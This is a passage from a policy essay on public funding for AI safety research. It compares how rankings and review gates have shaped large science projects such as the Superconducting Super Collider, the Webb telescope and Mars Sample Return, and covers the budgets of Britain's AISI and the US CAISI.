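Jobs in particular districts probably helped Roman. NASA manages the telescope from its Goddard centre in Maryland, with partners in Baltimore and southern California, so some members of Congress had an interest in defending it. But CMB-S4's researchers worked in more than 20 states and at several national laboratories. Spreading work around the country may help less than giving a few legislators a large project to defend. CMB-S4's telescopes would also have been built outside any congressional district.

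Money already spent made Roman harder to cancel. It was receiving well over $100 million a year when the White House first tried to end it, and each further year of spending left less to save by cancelling. Hertz's instruction to keep working at full speed therefore protected the mission politically as well as financially. CMB-S4, by contrast, had built prototypes, including a five-metre mirror, but had not started construction.

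The way each project was threatened may have mattered even more. The White House proposed Roman's cancellation in a public budget, and Congress had to decide whether to agree. CMB-S4's sponsors delayed it, then asked for new designs, and finally withdrew, so its supporters had fewer clear opportunities to ask Congress for help. Roman was also the responsibility of a single agency, so legislators knew whom to instruct.

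Disunity probably weakened CMB-S4, but Strait doubted that even complete unity would have saved it. Two cases can't establish which of these differences was decisive, but they suggest that a sponsor should give a top priority its own budget line and one responsible agency. The sponsor should also check that every office has agreed to provide the resources the project needs from it. For an AI safety project, those offices might include a national computing centre or the government body that arranges access to unreleased models.

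### Public money for AI safety

The British system has funded AISI well. AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to an opinion article in Mint. At that rate, the money would last about three and a half years.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the government's annual budget, ministers announced an additional £120 million, which is half as much again. If AISI spent it evenly over three years, its annual budget would rise to about £106 million. The package also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Ministers said the package was needed to protect infrastructure and public services from cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The Straits Times also linked it to recent incidents. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after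 AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

None of this required a ranking of research areas. The money is for AISI as an institution, and its leaders can still decide how to divide it between testing models and outside research. A ranking could help them do that.

CAISI has much less money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brought that year's total to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that carrying out the tasks the White House has given CAISI would take $26 million a year for a limited version and up to $84 million for a fully equipped one.

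IFP started from the tasks in the AI Action Plan, consulted leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with AISI's. It allowed $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. Management, contracts, computing and other costs made up the rest.

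This estimate is useful but doesn't establish priorities. If Congress provided $50 million, it would need to know which tasks to drop, but IFP estimated costs for only the two versions. IFP supports a larger CAISI, and some of the organisations it consulted might win contracts from one, but the total isn't obviously too high. IFP set computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million, which looks low for an agency that would have to test leading models continuously.

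The White House requested $27 million for CAISI in 2027, close to IFP's limited version. CAISI would normally have to wait for a full-year appropriation to get the increase. NIST could act sooner, because IFP estimates that its leaders can redirect roughly 70% of its $1.1 billion main research account. Raising CAISI from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the redirectable money. That increase would come at the expense of NIST's other laboratories, so this would be a good occasion for an agreed ranking.

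### The White House's priorities for 2028

The White House's memo for 2027 listed AI safety research, including interpretability, AI security and better ways to measure and evaluate AI systems, as MeriTalk reported in September 2025. The 2028 memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, has no such entries. In it, Kratsios and Vought (2026) made AI a priority mainly as a tool for other sciences and told agencies to support the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

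An agency that wants to fund interpretability in 2028 will therefore find it harder to cite the memo in its request. It could still cite the 2025 Action Plan, the basis for AI Forge. It could also cite the memo's general principles, because Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to favour work that companies are unlikely to do themselves. They also want agencies to keep "gap maps" that compare the research they fund with the unsolved problems in each field. An AI safety ranking, with an estimate of existing spending on each area, would be a reasonable first draft of such a map.

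Kratsios and Vought are less enthusiastic about choosing grants by consensus. They wrote that consensus-driven peer review is good at advancing established work, and encouraged agencies to add other methods, such as a "golden ticket" that lets a single reviewer recommend an unconventional proposal. The golden ticket resembles the Danish scheme for protecting unusual ideas, and a funder could use it within each area of an agreed list.

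### Political control of grants

A proposed rule would affect rankings much more. On 29 May 2026, OMB and more than 40 agencies proposed that senior political appointees review every discretionary grant before an agency awards it. Each award would have to "demonstrably advance the President’s policy priorities", according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026).

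The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns on science policy, objected in a formal comment, pointing out that the appointees could not defer to peer reviewers' recommendations. Agencies could also end a grant that no longer served their current priorities, and the recipient would have no right of appeal.

Under this rule, an appointee could block an interpretability grant even after experts had ranked the field first, Congress had funded it and reviewers had chosen the proposal. Even if the award went through, a three-year project that began when the White House listed interpretability as a priority could look vulnerable a year later, when the next memo left it out. Researchers might reasonably avoid long projects, or describe their work in whatever terms were popular. The rule would also restrict foreign collaboration, which could rule out some of the joint research that the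 Singapore Consensus encourages.

Supporters of the rule can argue that elected governments are entitled to direct public money and that expert reviewers have their own interests. FAS itself thinks peer review has become slow and averse to risk. But a government can set its priorities when it designs a programme, before researchers spend months preparing applications. If OMB keeps the additional review, FAS wants appointees to decide within 30 days, using criteria the agency has already published, and to explain any rejection in writing. Applicants would then at least know whether an appointee had overruled the experts and why.

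Congress has temporarily blocked the rule. The stopgap budget that President Trump signed on 3 September 2026 bars the government from putting the rule into effect until the stopgap expires, on 11 December at the latest. Later in September, the White House dropped a separate plan for a board of appointees with a direct role in NIH grants, after senior appropriators objected. Both episodes suggest that Congress will defend the process for choosing grants as well as the total budget, though perhaps not every time.

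### Using expert opinion to ask for money

Advocates have already used expert consensus to ask for AI safety funding. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a June 2025 FAS proposal, cited "substantial expert consensus" on three research priorities: understanding unexpected AI capabilities, securing AI hardware and infrastructure, and preparing for a world with many AI agents.

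Kraprayoon used them to support a request for new institutions and money. Under this proposal, the White House and the NSF would write the priorities into national plans. DARPA and the NSF would lead a consortium of companies and universities, and a new fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, including its grants. Without new money, agencies could move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research budgets to security and assurance. That would be $165 million to $330 million of the roughly $3.3 billion the government spent on non-defence AI research in 2025.

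The priorities closely resemble the results and recommendations of the 2025 expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues. If the proposal relied on that survey, "substantial" was too strong a word, because few people had rated most of the leading areas. The survey also can't support the $40 million figure, because nobody asked the experts about a fellowship.

A convener can expect other people to quote its ranking without the caveats, because advocates have to simplify and an official with ten minutes to read a proposal won't study the number of raters. The convener should write a short, accurate summary for them to use, with a sentence on which conclusions the ranking does not support.

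### Has an AI safety ranking changed a budget?

There is no clear evidence that an expert ranking of AI safety research has changed a public budget. To show that a ranking had this effect, one would want a document in which the people controlling the money cited it, and a decision that differed from their previous plans. Congress's 2018 report on WFIRST meets both conditions. Nothing comparable exists for the 2025 survey, the Singapore Consensus or the RAND and Irregular list.

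AI Forge is the most plausible candidate. Weeks after Kraprayoon proposed a consortium led by DARPA and the NSF, the White House recommended a DARPA programme in its Action Plan, and the two agencies then developed that programme jointly. However, its focus on interpretability, control and robustness only partly matches Kraprayoon's priorities. Many groups were also advising the White House at the time, and officials may have settled on the idea before June. CAISI's proposed increase is a weaker candidate, because the White House requested it for testing advanced models and assessing foreign ones, tasks it had already assigned to CAISI.

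Even an official priority may have little effect on grants. FAS's *Trust Issues* estimated how much of the AI funding from the NSF's computing directorate went to "trustworthy AI", meaning interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. The estimates came from classifying random samples of 100 grants a year from 2018 to 2022. The share stayed at around 10% to 15%, although national strategies had made trustworthy AI a goal since 2016. Interpretability received about 2%. Only privacy grew markedly, from under 1% to around 5% or 6%, and the report could not explain why.

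These estimates are rough because many of the sampled grants had nothing to do with AI, so a change in interpretability's share could come from one or two awards. The study also ended before the NSF had much time to respond to ChatGPT. But its findings are consistent with what happened to CMB-S4, which was endorsed for a decade, though no agency treated it as its own project.

AI safety rankings may be useful despite the lack of evidence. They are recent, budgets take years to change, and officials may read a list without citing it. The rankings' influence would be much easier to trace if funders published, with each new programme, which rankings they consulted and where they departed from them.

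## What happens when a top priority costs more than planned

If the cost of a top priority keeps rising, the funder has to find the extra money somewhere, and smaller projects lower on the list are usually the easiest to cut. Particle physicists, astronomers and planetary scientists have all seen the cost of a top priority rise far above plan. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after construction had begun. NASA finished the James Webb Space Telescope at roughly ten times its early estimate. Congress ended Mars Sample Return before the samples had been brought back to Earth.

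### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider would have been the world's largest particle accelerator, with an 87-kilometre ring of magnets south of Dallas. Physicists hoped to use it to find the Higgs boson, a particle that helps explain why other particles have mass. An advisory panel recommended a machine of this kind in 1983, and the Reagan administration promoted it as a way to regain American leadership in the field.

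| Date | Estimated cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $4 billion | The Department of Energy developed the design |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | The department proposed the project to Congress |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | The House voted 331–92 to go ahead with construction |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | The department kept the full-size design |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | Congress cancelled the project that October |

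The early figures are not strictly comparable because some left out costs that others included, according to *Federal Research* (1991) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

In 1989 a senior department official promised to build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, as FYI's *Looking Back* (1993) recounts. Late that year it became clear that a less risky design would cost roughly $2 billion more. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, suggested reducing the collision energy from 40 to 35 trillion electron volts, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. A panel of physicists unanimously chose to keep the full energy. Riordan (2016) argues in *A bridge too far* that the choice was partly political, because a smaller American machine would have looked too much like the Large Hadron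 Collider that Europe was planning, and Congress might have asked why the United States didn't just join that.

The magnet technology was immature when the project sought approval. By October 1988 the department had built eight prototypes of the main type, and only two had been even partly successful, according to *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Webre 1988). The 1991 estimate included a reserve of only $843 million, about a tenth of the total, for a machine that needed some 10,000 magnets. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that building on an empty site in Texas, instead of next to the existing laboratory at Fermilab, added about $2 billion.

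The last increase came largely from other causes. The $8.25 billion estimate left out $1.2 billion that the department expected other sources to pay. Congress's annual limits on funding also stretched the schedule, which GAO (1993) told Congress in June would add between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion. Those two items bring the total to between $11.05 billion and $11.85 billion, before any overrun on construction. The cost growth caused by the funding limits was part of the reason Congress cancelled the collider.

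GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) found in February that the contract for tunnels and buildings was also heading for $630 million over its $1.25 billion budget. The main contractor's accounts showed a net saving of $2.1 million on the project, but would have shown a deficit of $19.9 million if they had included all known cost increases. The department had also counted on $1.7 billion from foreign governments, but by then was confident of only about $400 million.

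Particular projects that lost money to the collider are hard to identify, but it did threaten other research. Webre calculated that construction would take 7% of all federal spending on basic research for five years, and 13% of the money for physical sciences, if those budgets did not grow. High-energy physicists made up about 3% of basic researchers. As costs rose, prominent physicists in other fields, including Philip Anderson of Princeton, publicly opposed the project. Congress was under heavy pressure to reduce the deficit when it cancelled the collider, so these physicists had little reason to expect that the savings would go to their own fields.

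Europe's collider survived its own cost overrun. The cost rose by over 50%, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, but the project reused an existing tunnel and did not face an annual vote on its survival. Physicists found the Higgs boson with it at about half its design energy. Riordan thinks a smaller machine at Fermilab would have survived and found the particle first. He may well be right, but the physicists who insisted on 40 trillion electron volts did not know, as he does, how heavy the Higgs boson would turn out to be.

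### The James Webb Space Telescope

Astronomers ranked Webb first in their 2000 survey.

| Date | Estimated cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About $1 billion | NASA accepted the survey's recommendation and started work |
| 2006 | $3.5 billion | NASA carried on, having cut the mirror from 8 to 6.5 metres |
| 2009 | $5.0 billion | NASA committed to a launch in June 2014 |
| 2010 | About $6.5 billion | NASA reorganised the project |
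| 2011 | $8.8 billion | Congress kept funding it but capped development costs at $8 billion |
| 2018 | $9.7 billion | NASA delayed the launch to 2021 and carried on |

The two earliest figures come from The Space Review's *Space science caught in a Webb*, and those for 2009, 2011 and 2018 come from GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021). The telescope launched in December 2021.

GAO puts the cost growth at 95%, measured from NASA's 2009 commitment. Project managers are usually judged this way, but the figure leaves out the $4 billion by which the estimate had already risen. The tenfold increase from the 2000 figure is more relevant to the astronomers, because they used that figure when they ranked the telescope. It somewhat overstates the growth, since none of these figures are adjusted for inflation and they don't all cover the same things.

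Much of the early cost growth came from optimism. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA in 2006, called it "an undercosting, not an overrun", because the original estimate had been far too low for the telescope astronomers wanted. Between 2002 and 2008, new technologies also took longer to develop than expected.

By 2010 these technologies were mostly working, and the JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel's *Final Report* (2010) blamed budgeting and management for the continuing cost growth. The budget was not based on an up-to-date estimate of each piece of work, and it left out problems the team already knew about. Reserves were below 20% in the two most expensive years, although the NASA centre in charge had a standard of 25%. NASA's leaders thought they had a 70% chance of launching on time and within budget, but the panel concluded that they had never had any chance of doing so.

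When money ran short, managers postponed work until the following year, which typically made that work two to three times as expensive because other tasks depended on it. Suppose a project has a budget of $400 million a year for work that costs $450 million a year. It postpones $50 million of work, which costs $125 million the next year. The second year's work then costs $575 million, and the shortfall has grown from $50 million to $175 million. The project has still stayed within its annual budget, so anyone checking only annual spending would see nothing wrong.

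Later delays had more to do with workmanship and testing. In 2019 NASA calculated that it had only a 12% chance of meeting its latest launch date, which it missed.

The Webb telescope was taking almost half of NASA's astrophysics budget by 2010, according to Popular Science's *James Webb Telescope Project Project Reviewed and Reorganized*. In July 2011 a House committee voted to give it nothing for the following year. John Culberson, a member of the subcommittee behind the vote, described it as "a shot across the bow" and told The Space Review that he expected the money to come back. Scientists elsewhere in NASA's programme feared that they would pay for the telescope's rescue. Seventeen of them said that no one should restore the money until there had been an open assessment of what the agency would lose, and the head of the main society for solar physicists raised similar concerns.

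The cost of the telescope, first choice in the 2000 survey, also threatened the first choice in the 2010 survey, the Roman telescope. The White House later tried to cancel Roman, partly because NASA still had to finish the earlier telescope.

### Mars Sample Return

Planetary scientists ranked bringing rocks back from Mars first in both of their last two surveys. The 2011 survey's cost limit of about $2.5 billion applied only to the first step, a rover to collect the rocks, not to the spacecraft needed to fetch them. The Perseverance rover landed in 2021 and has collected at least 33 samples, according to Payload's *House Minibus Bill Would Kill Mars Sample Return*. NASA planned to send a lander with a small rocket to lift the samples into orbit, where a European spacecraft would collect them.

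In September 2023 an independent review board put the cost of Mars Sample Return at $8 billion to $9.6 billion. NASA would need more than $1 billion a year for at least three years, according to *Mars Sample Return Scientifically Critical, But Eye-Poppingly Expensive*. The board criticised the programme's management and saw almost no chance of launching in 2027 or 2028 as planned. SpaceNews reported that the board thought the budget and schedule had been unrealistic from the beginning. The board's alternatives would have returned the samples later in the 2030s and might have cost more in total.

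The estimate then reached about $11 billion, with the samples arriving in 2040. NASA asked companies for cheaper ideas in 2024. By January 2025 it had options costing $5.8 billion to $7.7 billion, according to Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. NASA left the choice to the incoming administration. The new White House proposed cancelling the programme as "grossly overbudget", Scientific American reported. In January 2026 Congress agreed to end the programme in its existing form and provided $110 million for future Mars missions.

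As of late 2026, NASA has no approved mission to retrieve the samples, but in January 2027 a team will begin a year-long study of other ways to do it (Smith 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). The final report is due in winter 2027–28 (David 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). Four senators have asked for at least $400 million for future Mars missions in 2027. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission in 2028 and bring rocks back in 2031.

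The 2026 budget suggests how much Mars Sample Return might have taken from other work. NASA's planetary division received $2.54 billion, so a mission needing $1 billion that year would have used about 39% of it. Congress also kept at least ten planetary missions that the White House wanted to cancel, including three to Venus, the Juno spacecraft at Jupiter and New Horizons, which flew past Pluto. By the figures in The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, those ten together received about $369 million, little more than a third of what Mars Sample Return would have needed. Congress might have found money for both, but it would have been much harder.

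### How common cost growth is

Most NASA projects' costs do not grow as much as Webb's. GAO's 2019 annual review of NASA's major projects, based mostly on 2018 data, found average cost growth of 27.6% and an average launch delay of about 13 months, the longest since the reviews began in 2009. GAO said Webb was largely responsible for the worsening figures. In an earlier review, which covered 17 projects costing at least $250 million each and excluded Webb, average cost growth and delays had fallen by two-thirds since 2009, SpaceNews reported. GAO attributed the decline partly to better management and less reliance on immature technology.

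Both reviews measured cost growth starting from NASA's formal commitment to build. A survey committee ranks projects years before that, when costs usually have further to grow, so it should probably expect more growth than these averages.

Webre found that four accelerators the Department of Energy built in the 1980s cost an average of 46% more than planned, after inflation. This is a tiny sample. Two of the four finished on or near budget, while the others went over by 64% and 122%. If each had started with a $100 million budget and a 46% reserve, two would have had about $92 million left over between them, and the other two would have been about $94 million short in total. A shared reserve of almost the same total size would have covered all four. A funder should therefore hold some of the reserve itself, although teams will then compete to spend it.

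### Why first place can protect an expensive project

A ranking compares projects at their expected prices. If the top project's price later doubles, it keeps its place on the published list, and its supporters can keep citing that rank. An agency that cancels its community's first choice angers the whole field, as well as legislators whose districts have the jobs. Trimming ten smaller projects upsets fewer powerful people, even if those projects would produce more science for the money.

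Past spending also helps protect a project from being cut. In 1992, GAO's auditors told Congress in *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* that as the investment grew, funding would become more likely to continue even if costs rose and foreign partners did not pay. Congress still cancelled the collider a year later, so this protection has limits.

People who oppose stopping a project point to what the money has already achieved. In 2010, for example, Webb's reviewers severely criticised its managers but thought the team had invested wisely in new technology, so the funds spent so far "have not been wasted". Cancelling Webb would have thrown away most of that progress. Mars Sample Return would also have built on years of work with the Perseverance rover to select and seal samples that may contain signs of ancient life. European engineers had designed a spacecraft to meet an American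 rocket that may now never fly.

Past work is a good reason to continue a project when it makes the rest of the project cheaper or more likely to succeed. Money already spent that the funder can't recover is not in itself a reason to spend more. The funder should compare the remaining cost with the value of the finished project and with what else the same money could fund.

By that test, the 2018 decision to finish Webb was easy to defend, because the latest increase was $828 million, less than a tenth of the total, and most of the telescope was already built. The collider was much harder to defend in 1993, when Congress and Texas had spent about $2 billion of the more than $11 billion it was expected to cost. Finishing it would have cost roughly $9 billion, more than the department's 1991 estimate for the entire project. Most of the spending on Mars Sample Return was also still to come.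 Congress could reasonably finish Webb and stop the other two, regardless of their rank.

The test is easy to abuse, though. A team could say every year that it needs just £10 million more to finish something worth £15 million. Paying would look sensible each time, but after four years the funder would have spent £40 million. Independent people should estimate the remaining cost and check how wrong the team's previous estimates were. The Webb telescope's cost estimate, for example, rose by 78% between 2009 and 2011.

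Stopping early costs far less than stopping late. Webre advised in 1988 that if the collider was unlikely to reach construction, it should be cancelled sooner. In their 2020 survey, astronomers tried to make it easier to change direction early. They asked NASA to develop the technology for large telescopes before committing to build them, so that if one stalled, NASA could move another forward, as SpaceNews reported. This requires more money at the start, some of it for telescopes that will never be built, but that seems better than discovering the problem after spending $2 billion.

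### Cost growth in AI safety research

Most publicly funded AI safety work is very different from these projects. The Alignment Project's 60 grants average about £450,000, so one bad estimate can't ruin the programme. If one grant doubled in cost, covering the overrun would use up the money for about one other grant. If each grant's cost varied independently with a standard deviation of 40%, the average cost across all 60 would have a standard deviation of only about 5% (40% divided by the square root of 60).

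Small grants do not protect a funder from cost increases that affect every team at once. Suppose salaries make up 60% of a programme's costs and computing 30%. If salaries rise by 10% and computing bills by 30%, the whole programme costs 15% more. A budget planned for 60 grants then pays for about 52 grants' worth of work.

Funders may not notice when a project costs more than planned, because a grant is usually for a fixed sum. A team whose costs rise will run fewer experiments, test an older model or let a researcher go early, and the project will still finish on budget. To detect this, a funder could ask each team to list in its final report any planned work it could not afford. The funder should make clear that an honest answer won't count against the team, since researchers who depend on future grants will otherwise be tempted to say that everything went to plan.

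There is little public evidence on how fast costs are rising for these researchers. Funders have published individual budgets, but no one seems to have tracked what academic safety teams pay for staff and computing from year to year. The budgets are also hard to compare because some, like AI Forge's cap, leave out computing.

Computing costs can rise even when chips get cheaper, because a team studying the newest models often needs a larger experiment each year. Salaries are even harder for a public funder to control, because AI companies compete for the same people. A funder could reasonably plan for increases in both, but any precise rate of increase for public safety research is probably a guess.

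#### Where a large commitment could go wrong

Shared computing is the safest of the likely large projects because a funder can buy it in parts. If prices rise, a cluster with two-thirds of the planned chips is still useful, unlike two-thirds of the Super Collider's ring. A delay would make researchers wait, but it may get the funder better chips for the same money. It would make sense to buy a cluster in batches and check how much researchers use each one before ordering the next. The risk is that the funder protects the number of chips by cutting the engineers who help people use them. The Department of Energy considered something similar for the Super Collider when it looked at postponing parts of the detectors to stay within budget, which would have left physicists with an accelerator but without all the instruments they needed to see the results.

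A secure facility for testing unreleased models has more in common with Webb. Few people have built one, and the security requirements could become stricter as models become more capable. A partly built facility would also be hard to use, because a company is unlikely to hand over its most valuable model until the protections are complete. A funder could start with a small pilot and one willing company, then ask for an estimate for the full facility. If no company will take part in the pilot, the funder finds out before paying for the full facility.

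A new national laboratory would carry some of the Super Collider's risks. Many accomplished physicists were unwilling to move to Texas permanently, and the project had to assemble its management from scratch. An AI safety laboratory would also need scarce specialists who already have good jobs. Expanding an existing institute would avoid some of these problems, but it would probably still have to compete on salaries.

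Britain is planning a £100 million laboratory in a neighbouring field, detecting biological threats with AI. If its cost grew by the 27.6% that GAO found for NASA's projects, the overrun would be slightly more than the Alignment Project's entire £27 million budget. Space missions are a poor guide to the cost of a laboratory, and ministers would not have to take the money from alignment grants. But the comparison shows that an overrun on one building could use up the budget for dozens of small projects. A funder that puts large and small projects in the same programme could limit the share that any single project may take in a year, say to a quarter, and require a fresh decision from ministers to exceed it.

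## Reviewing funded work and deciding whether to continue

Requiring a new decision to continue funding protects the rest of a programme only if somebody might refuse. In most reviews of public research, refusal isn't a real possibility. The team reports its progress, the reviewers suggest improvements and the next payment arrives on schedule.

The funder sets the date of a review gate when the work begins, so the team can't delay the review until there is good news. The funder also writes the criteria before seeing any results, because people who have spent two years on a project can describe almost anything as progress. Someone at the review has the authority to stop the work, preferably someone who doesn't need it to succeed. The funder has already decided where the money would go if the work stopped.

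Funders tend to forget to plan where a stopped project's money will go. A manager who ends a weak project and loses its budget gains nothing and angers the team. Even savings often stay with the project that made them. NASA's IMAP spacecraft launched three months early in September 2025 with $22.2 million of its development money unspent. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual audit of the agency's major projects, all of it went into the mission's own operating budget. That may have been sensible, but a funder that wants its managers to stop weak projects should name the project that would get the money next before the review.

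### NASA's Key Decision Points

A NASA project needs a senior official's approval before it can enter each new phase.

1. Key Decision Point A. NASA checks that the concept is feasible, and the team starts comparing designs and making rough cost estimates.
2. Key Decision Point B. After reviews of the requirements and the overall design, the team can begin the preliminary design and finish developing new technology.
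3. Key Decision Point C. NASA commits to a cost and a launch date, known as the baseline, and the team can start building. Auditors measure overruns from here.
4. Key Decision Point D. The team shows that the design is stable and the parts are ready to assemble and test.
5. Key Decision Point E. The team shows that the hardware, software and staff are ready for launch and operations.
6. Key Decision Point F. NASA decides to end the mission and close it down.

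An independent Standing Review Board examines the project, as NASA's *General FAQs* describes, but an official decides whether it continues. For projects over $2 billion, that official is NASA's associate administrator. For cheaper projects, it is the head of the directorate that runs them, who also has to defend the directorate's programme to everyone outside it.

At Key Decision Point C, a major NASA project normally has to show a joint confidence level of 70%, meaning a 70% chance of meeting both its budget and its schedule. Analysts build a model of the schedule, attach costs and risks to each task, and run it many times with different random outcomes. The confidence level is the share of runs that meet both targets. Suppose 800 of 1,000 runs stay within budget and 800 finish on time. The number that do both could be anywhere from 600 to 800, so a project with an 80% chance of meeting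 each target can still fail the test. NASA's *Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level (JCL) Requirements Updates* (2019) revised the points at which projects costing $1 billion or more must do this calculation.

Even if the 70% figure is accurate, three projects in ten will miss a target. The figure also depends on which risks analysts include in the model, and the Webb telescope's 70% estimate was far too optimistic.

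NASA gives the project manager a budget that includes a reserve, and headquarters can hold back a further reserve that the manager has to ask for.

NASA must report to Congress if a project's development costs are likely to grow 15% above the baseline, or if a major milestone is likely to slip by six months. If costs grow by more than 30%, NASA must set a new baseline and stop spending on the project unless Congress reauthorises it within 18 months.

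### The Department of Energy's Critical Decisions

The Department of Energy's Order 413.3B sets five gates for large construction projects, including the particle accelerators that P5 ranks.

- Critical Decision 0. The department agrees that there is a need, without choosing how to meet it. CMB-S4 got this far in 2019.
- Critical Decision 1. It compares the options, picks one and sets a cost range.
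- Critical Decision 2. It fixes the scope, cost and completion date.
- Critical Decision 3. It allows construction to start.
- Critical Decision 4. It confirms that the finished project does what the department paid for, and operations can begin.

The most useful rule applies before Critical Decision 2. If the top of the cost range grows by more than 50%, the department must reconsider whether it picked the right option. NASA's thresholds don't apply this early because a project has no baseline yet, and much of Webb's cost growth came before it had one.

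A 50% allowance is generous, though. The Super Collider's estimated cost rose by about 40% before the department settled on the full-size design, so the rule would not have forced anyone to reconsider the smaller machine.

### The National Science Foundation's design reviews

The NSF doesn't usually build its large facilities itself. It funds universities and nonprofits to do so, and reviews their designs first.

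1. At the conceptual design review, the team explains what the facility is for, roughly how it would work and what it might cost.
2. At the preliminary design review, the team presents a design detailed enough to support a proper cost estimate, with a reserve for foreseeable risks.
3. At the final design review, the team shows that it is ready to build, with firm costs, partners and a site.
4. The National Science Board, which governs the NSF, authorises construction up to a stated cost.

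The NSF's rule on overruns is stricter than NASA's. If costs grow beyond the reserve, the team must first try to save money by reducing the project's scope, for example by leaving out an instrument. The team therefore needs an ordered list of things it could drop before construction starts. The list works like the decision rules in a decadal survey, but for a single project.

### DARPA's go or no-go milestones

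DARPA's research programmes usually last a few years. In the 1970s its director, George Heilmeier, drew up a list of questions for anyone proposing one, and the last asks what the "mid-term and final exams" will be. The agency typically turns the answer into gates like this:

1. The call for proposals divides the programme into phases and gives numerical targets for each. A programme on finding planted flaws in AI models might require teams to find 60% of them in the first phase and 85% in the second.
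2. DARPA signs a contract for the first phase, with later phases as options.
3. At the end of the phase, DARPA measures the results, often with the help of a separate test team.
4. The programme manager recommends which teams should continue, and DARPA takes up their options. The other contracts run out.

In this system, a team's work ends unless somebody decides to continue it. To cancel a NASA spacecraft, an official has to confront its supporters, but a DARPA manager can let an option lapse. AI Forge's 12-month awards also end by default, after a final demonstration. NASA does something similar with its cheapest missions. It told a defence industry association that they typically have a cost cap and face cancellation if they miss their cost goals (NASA, 2018).

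DARPA's approach suits problems with a measurable answer. It also gives a lot of power to one programme manager, who usually designed the programme and chose its targets.

### The Giant Magellan and Thirty Meter telescopes

The NSF's choice between two giant telescopes shows that a carefully run review gate can leave a decision unsettled. The 2020 astronomy survey's top ground-based priority was for the United States to help build extremely large telescopes. One of the two, the Giant Magellan Telescope, is under construction in Chile. Backers of the other, the Thirty Meter Telescope, want to build it on Mauna Kea in Hawaii, where protesters who regard the summit as sacred halted construction in 2019. The backers have an alternative site in the Canary Islands.

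AIP reported that in February 2024 the National Science Board limited the NSF's contribution to $1.6 billion and asked for a plan to select one telescope. That July, five outside experts with no conflicts of interest met both teams. These are the main figures in NSF's *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024).

| | Giant Magellan | Thirty Meter |
|---|---|---|
| Main mirror | 25.4 metres | 30 metres |
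| Total cost | $2.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Already committed by partners | $850 million | $1.7 billion |
| Needed from the NSF | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cost of final design | $103 million | $144 million |
| Site | Available | Unresolved |

The Thirty Meter partners had committed twice as much but had a bigger gap to fill. Even if they reached their target of $2 billion, the NSF's share would bring the total to $3.6 billion, $300 million short of the estimated cost.

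The NSF's director had asked the panel eight questions, on matters such as partners, risks, governance and public engagement, but had not asked which telescope the NSF should choose. The panel found both telescopes ready to enter final design, though it warned that the Thirty Meter team could not finish that phase without a site. McKenzie (2024), in *GMT and TMT Still in Limbo after External Review*, reported that the panel declined to express a preference.

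The panel's most worrying answer was about the budget. Either telescope would need more than $200 million a year for at least five to seven years, but the NSF's whole construction account had averaged $187 million a year over the previous decade. Without extra money from Congress, building one telescope would displace or seriously delay almost every other project, including CMB-S4.

The panel noted that every project that had entered the final design phase was eventually built. Astronomers therefore had good reason to treat entry as the decision to build, although it does not formally commit the NSF to construction.

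In its May 2025 budget request, the NSF announced that Giant Magellan would advance and Thirty Meter would not. Civil Beat's *Funding Cuts May Doom the Long Stalled Thirty Meter Telescope* (2025) reported that the reason was the "unaffordability" of funding two such telescopes. That doesn't explain why the NSF chose Giant Magellan over Thirty Meter. In a presentation for the Thirty Meter project, Liu (2025) called the rationale "opaque" and pointed out that his project, too, had promised in writing not to ask for new NSF money during final design. Giant Magellan entered final design on 12 June 2025 at no cost to the NSF, according to a timeline published by the National Academies.

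The NSF's choice of Giant Magellan was easy to defend because the telescope was cheaper and had a site. But the NSF had never published criteria for choosing, so supporters of the losing project could reasonably say that it had passed every test.

Congress then reopened the question by directing the NSF, in its 2026 spending agreement, to "immediately advance" both telescopes into final design review at no federal cost. NAOJ, the Japanese national observatory, reproduced the passage. Ed Case, a congressman from Hawaii who had asked for the instruction, saw no reason to narrow the options prematurely, according to Civil Beat's *The Thirty Meter Telescope Is Still Alive for Now* (2026).

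On 2 December 2026 the NSF moved the Thirty Meter Telescope into final design. EconoTimes' *NSF Advances Thirty-Meter Telescope Project to Final Design Phase* (2026) reports that the project must pass quarterly checks on its finances, governance, technical plans and site to stay in that phase. It must then pass a review by an outside panel, which won't guarantee construction.

Congress had a reasonable case for keeping a second option. Giant Magellan could still run into trouble, and only the Thirty Meter Telescope would observe the northern sky. The decision was also easy because the projects are paying for their own final designs, so rejecting one would have freed no federal money for other work.

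The expensive decision will come later, when both teams will have spent more and be harder to refuse. Giant Magellan's president hopes to finish final design by mid-2027 and start full construction in the 2028 financial year, according to Space.com's *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe*. The quarterly checks are an improvement because a project that still has no site could now drop out under a rule it knew in advance. Before either team finishes, the NSF should also publish how it will choose between them if both pass.

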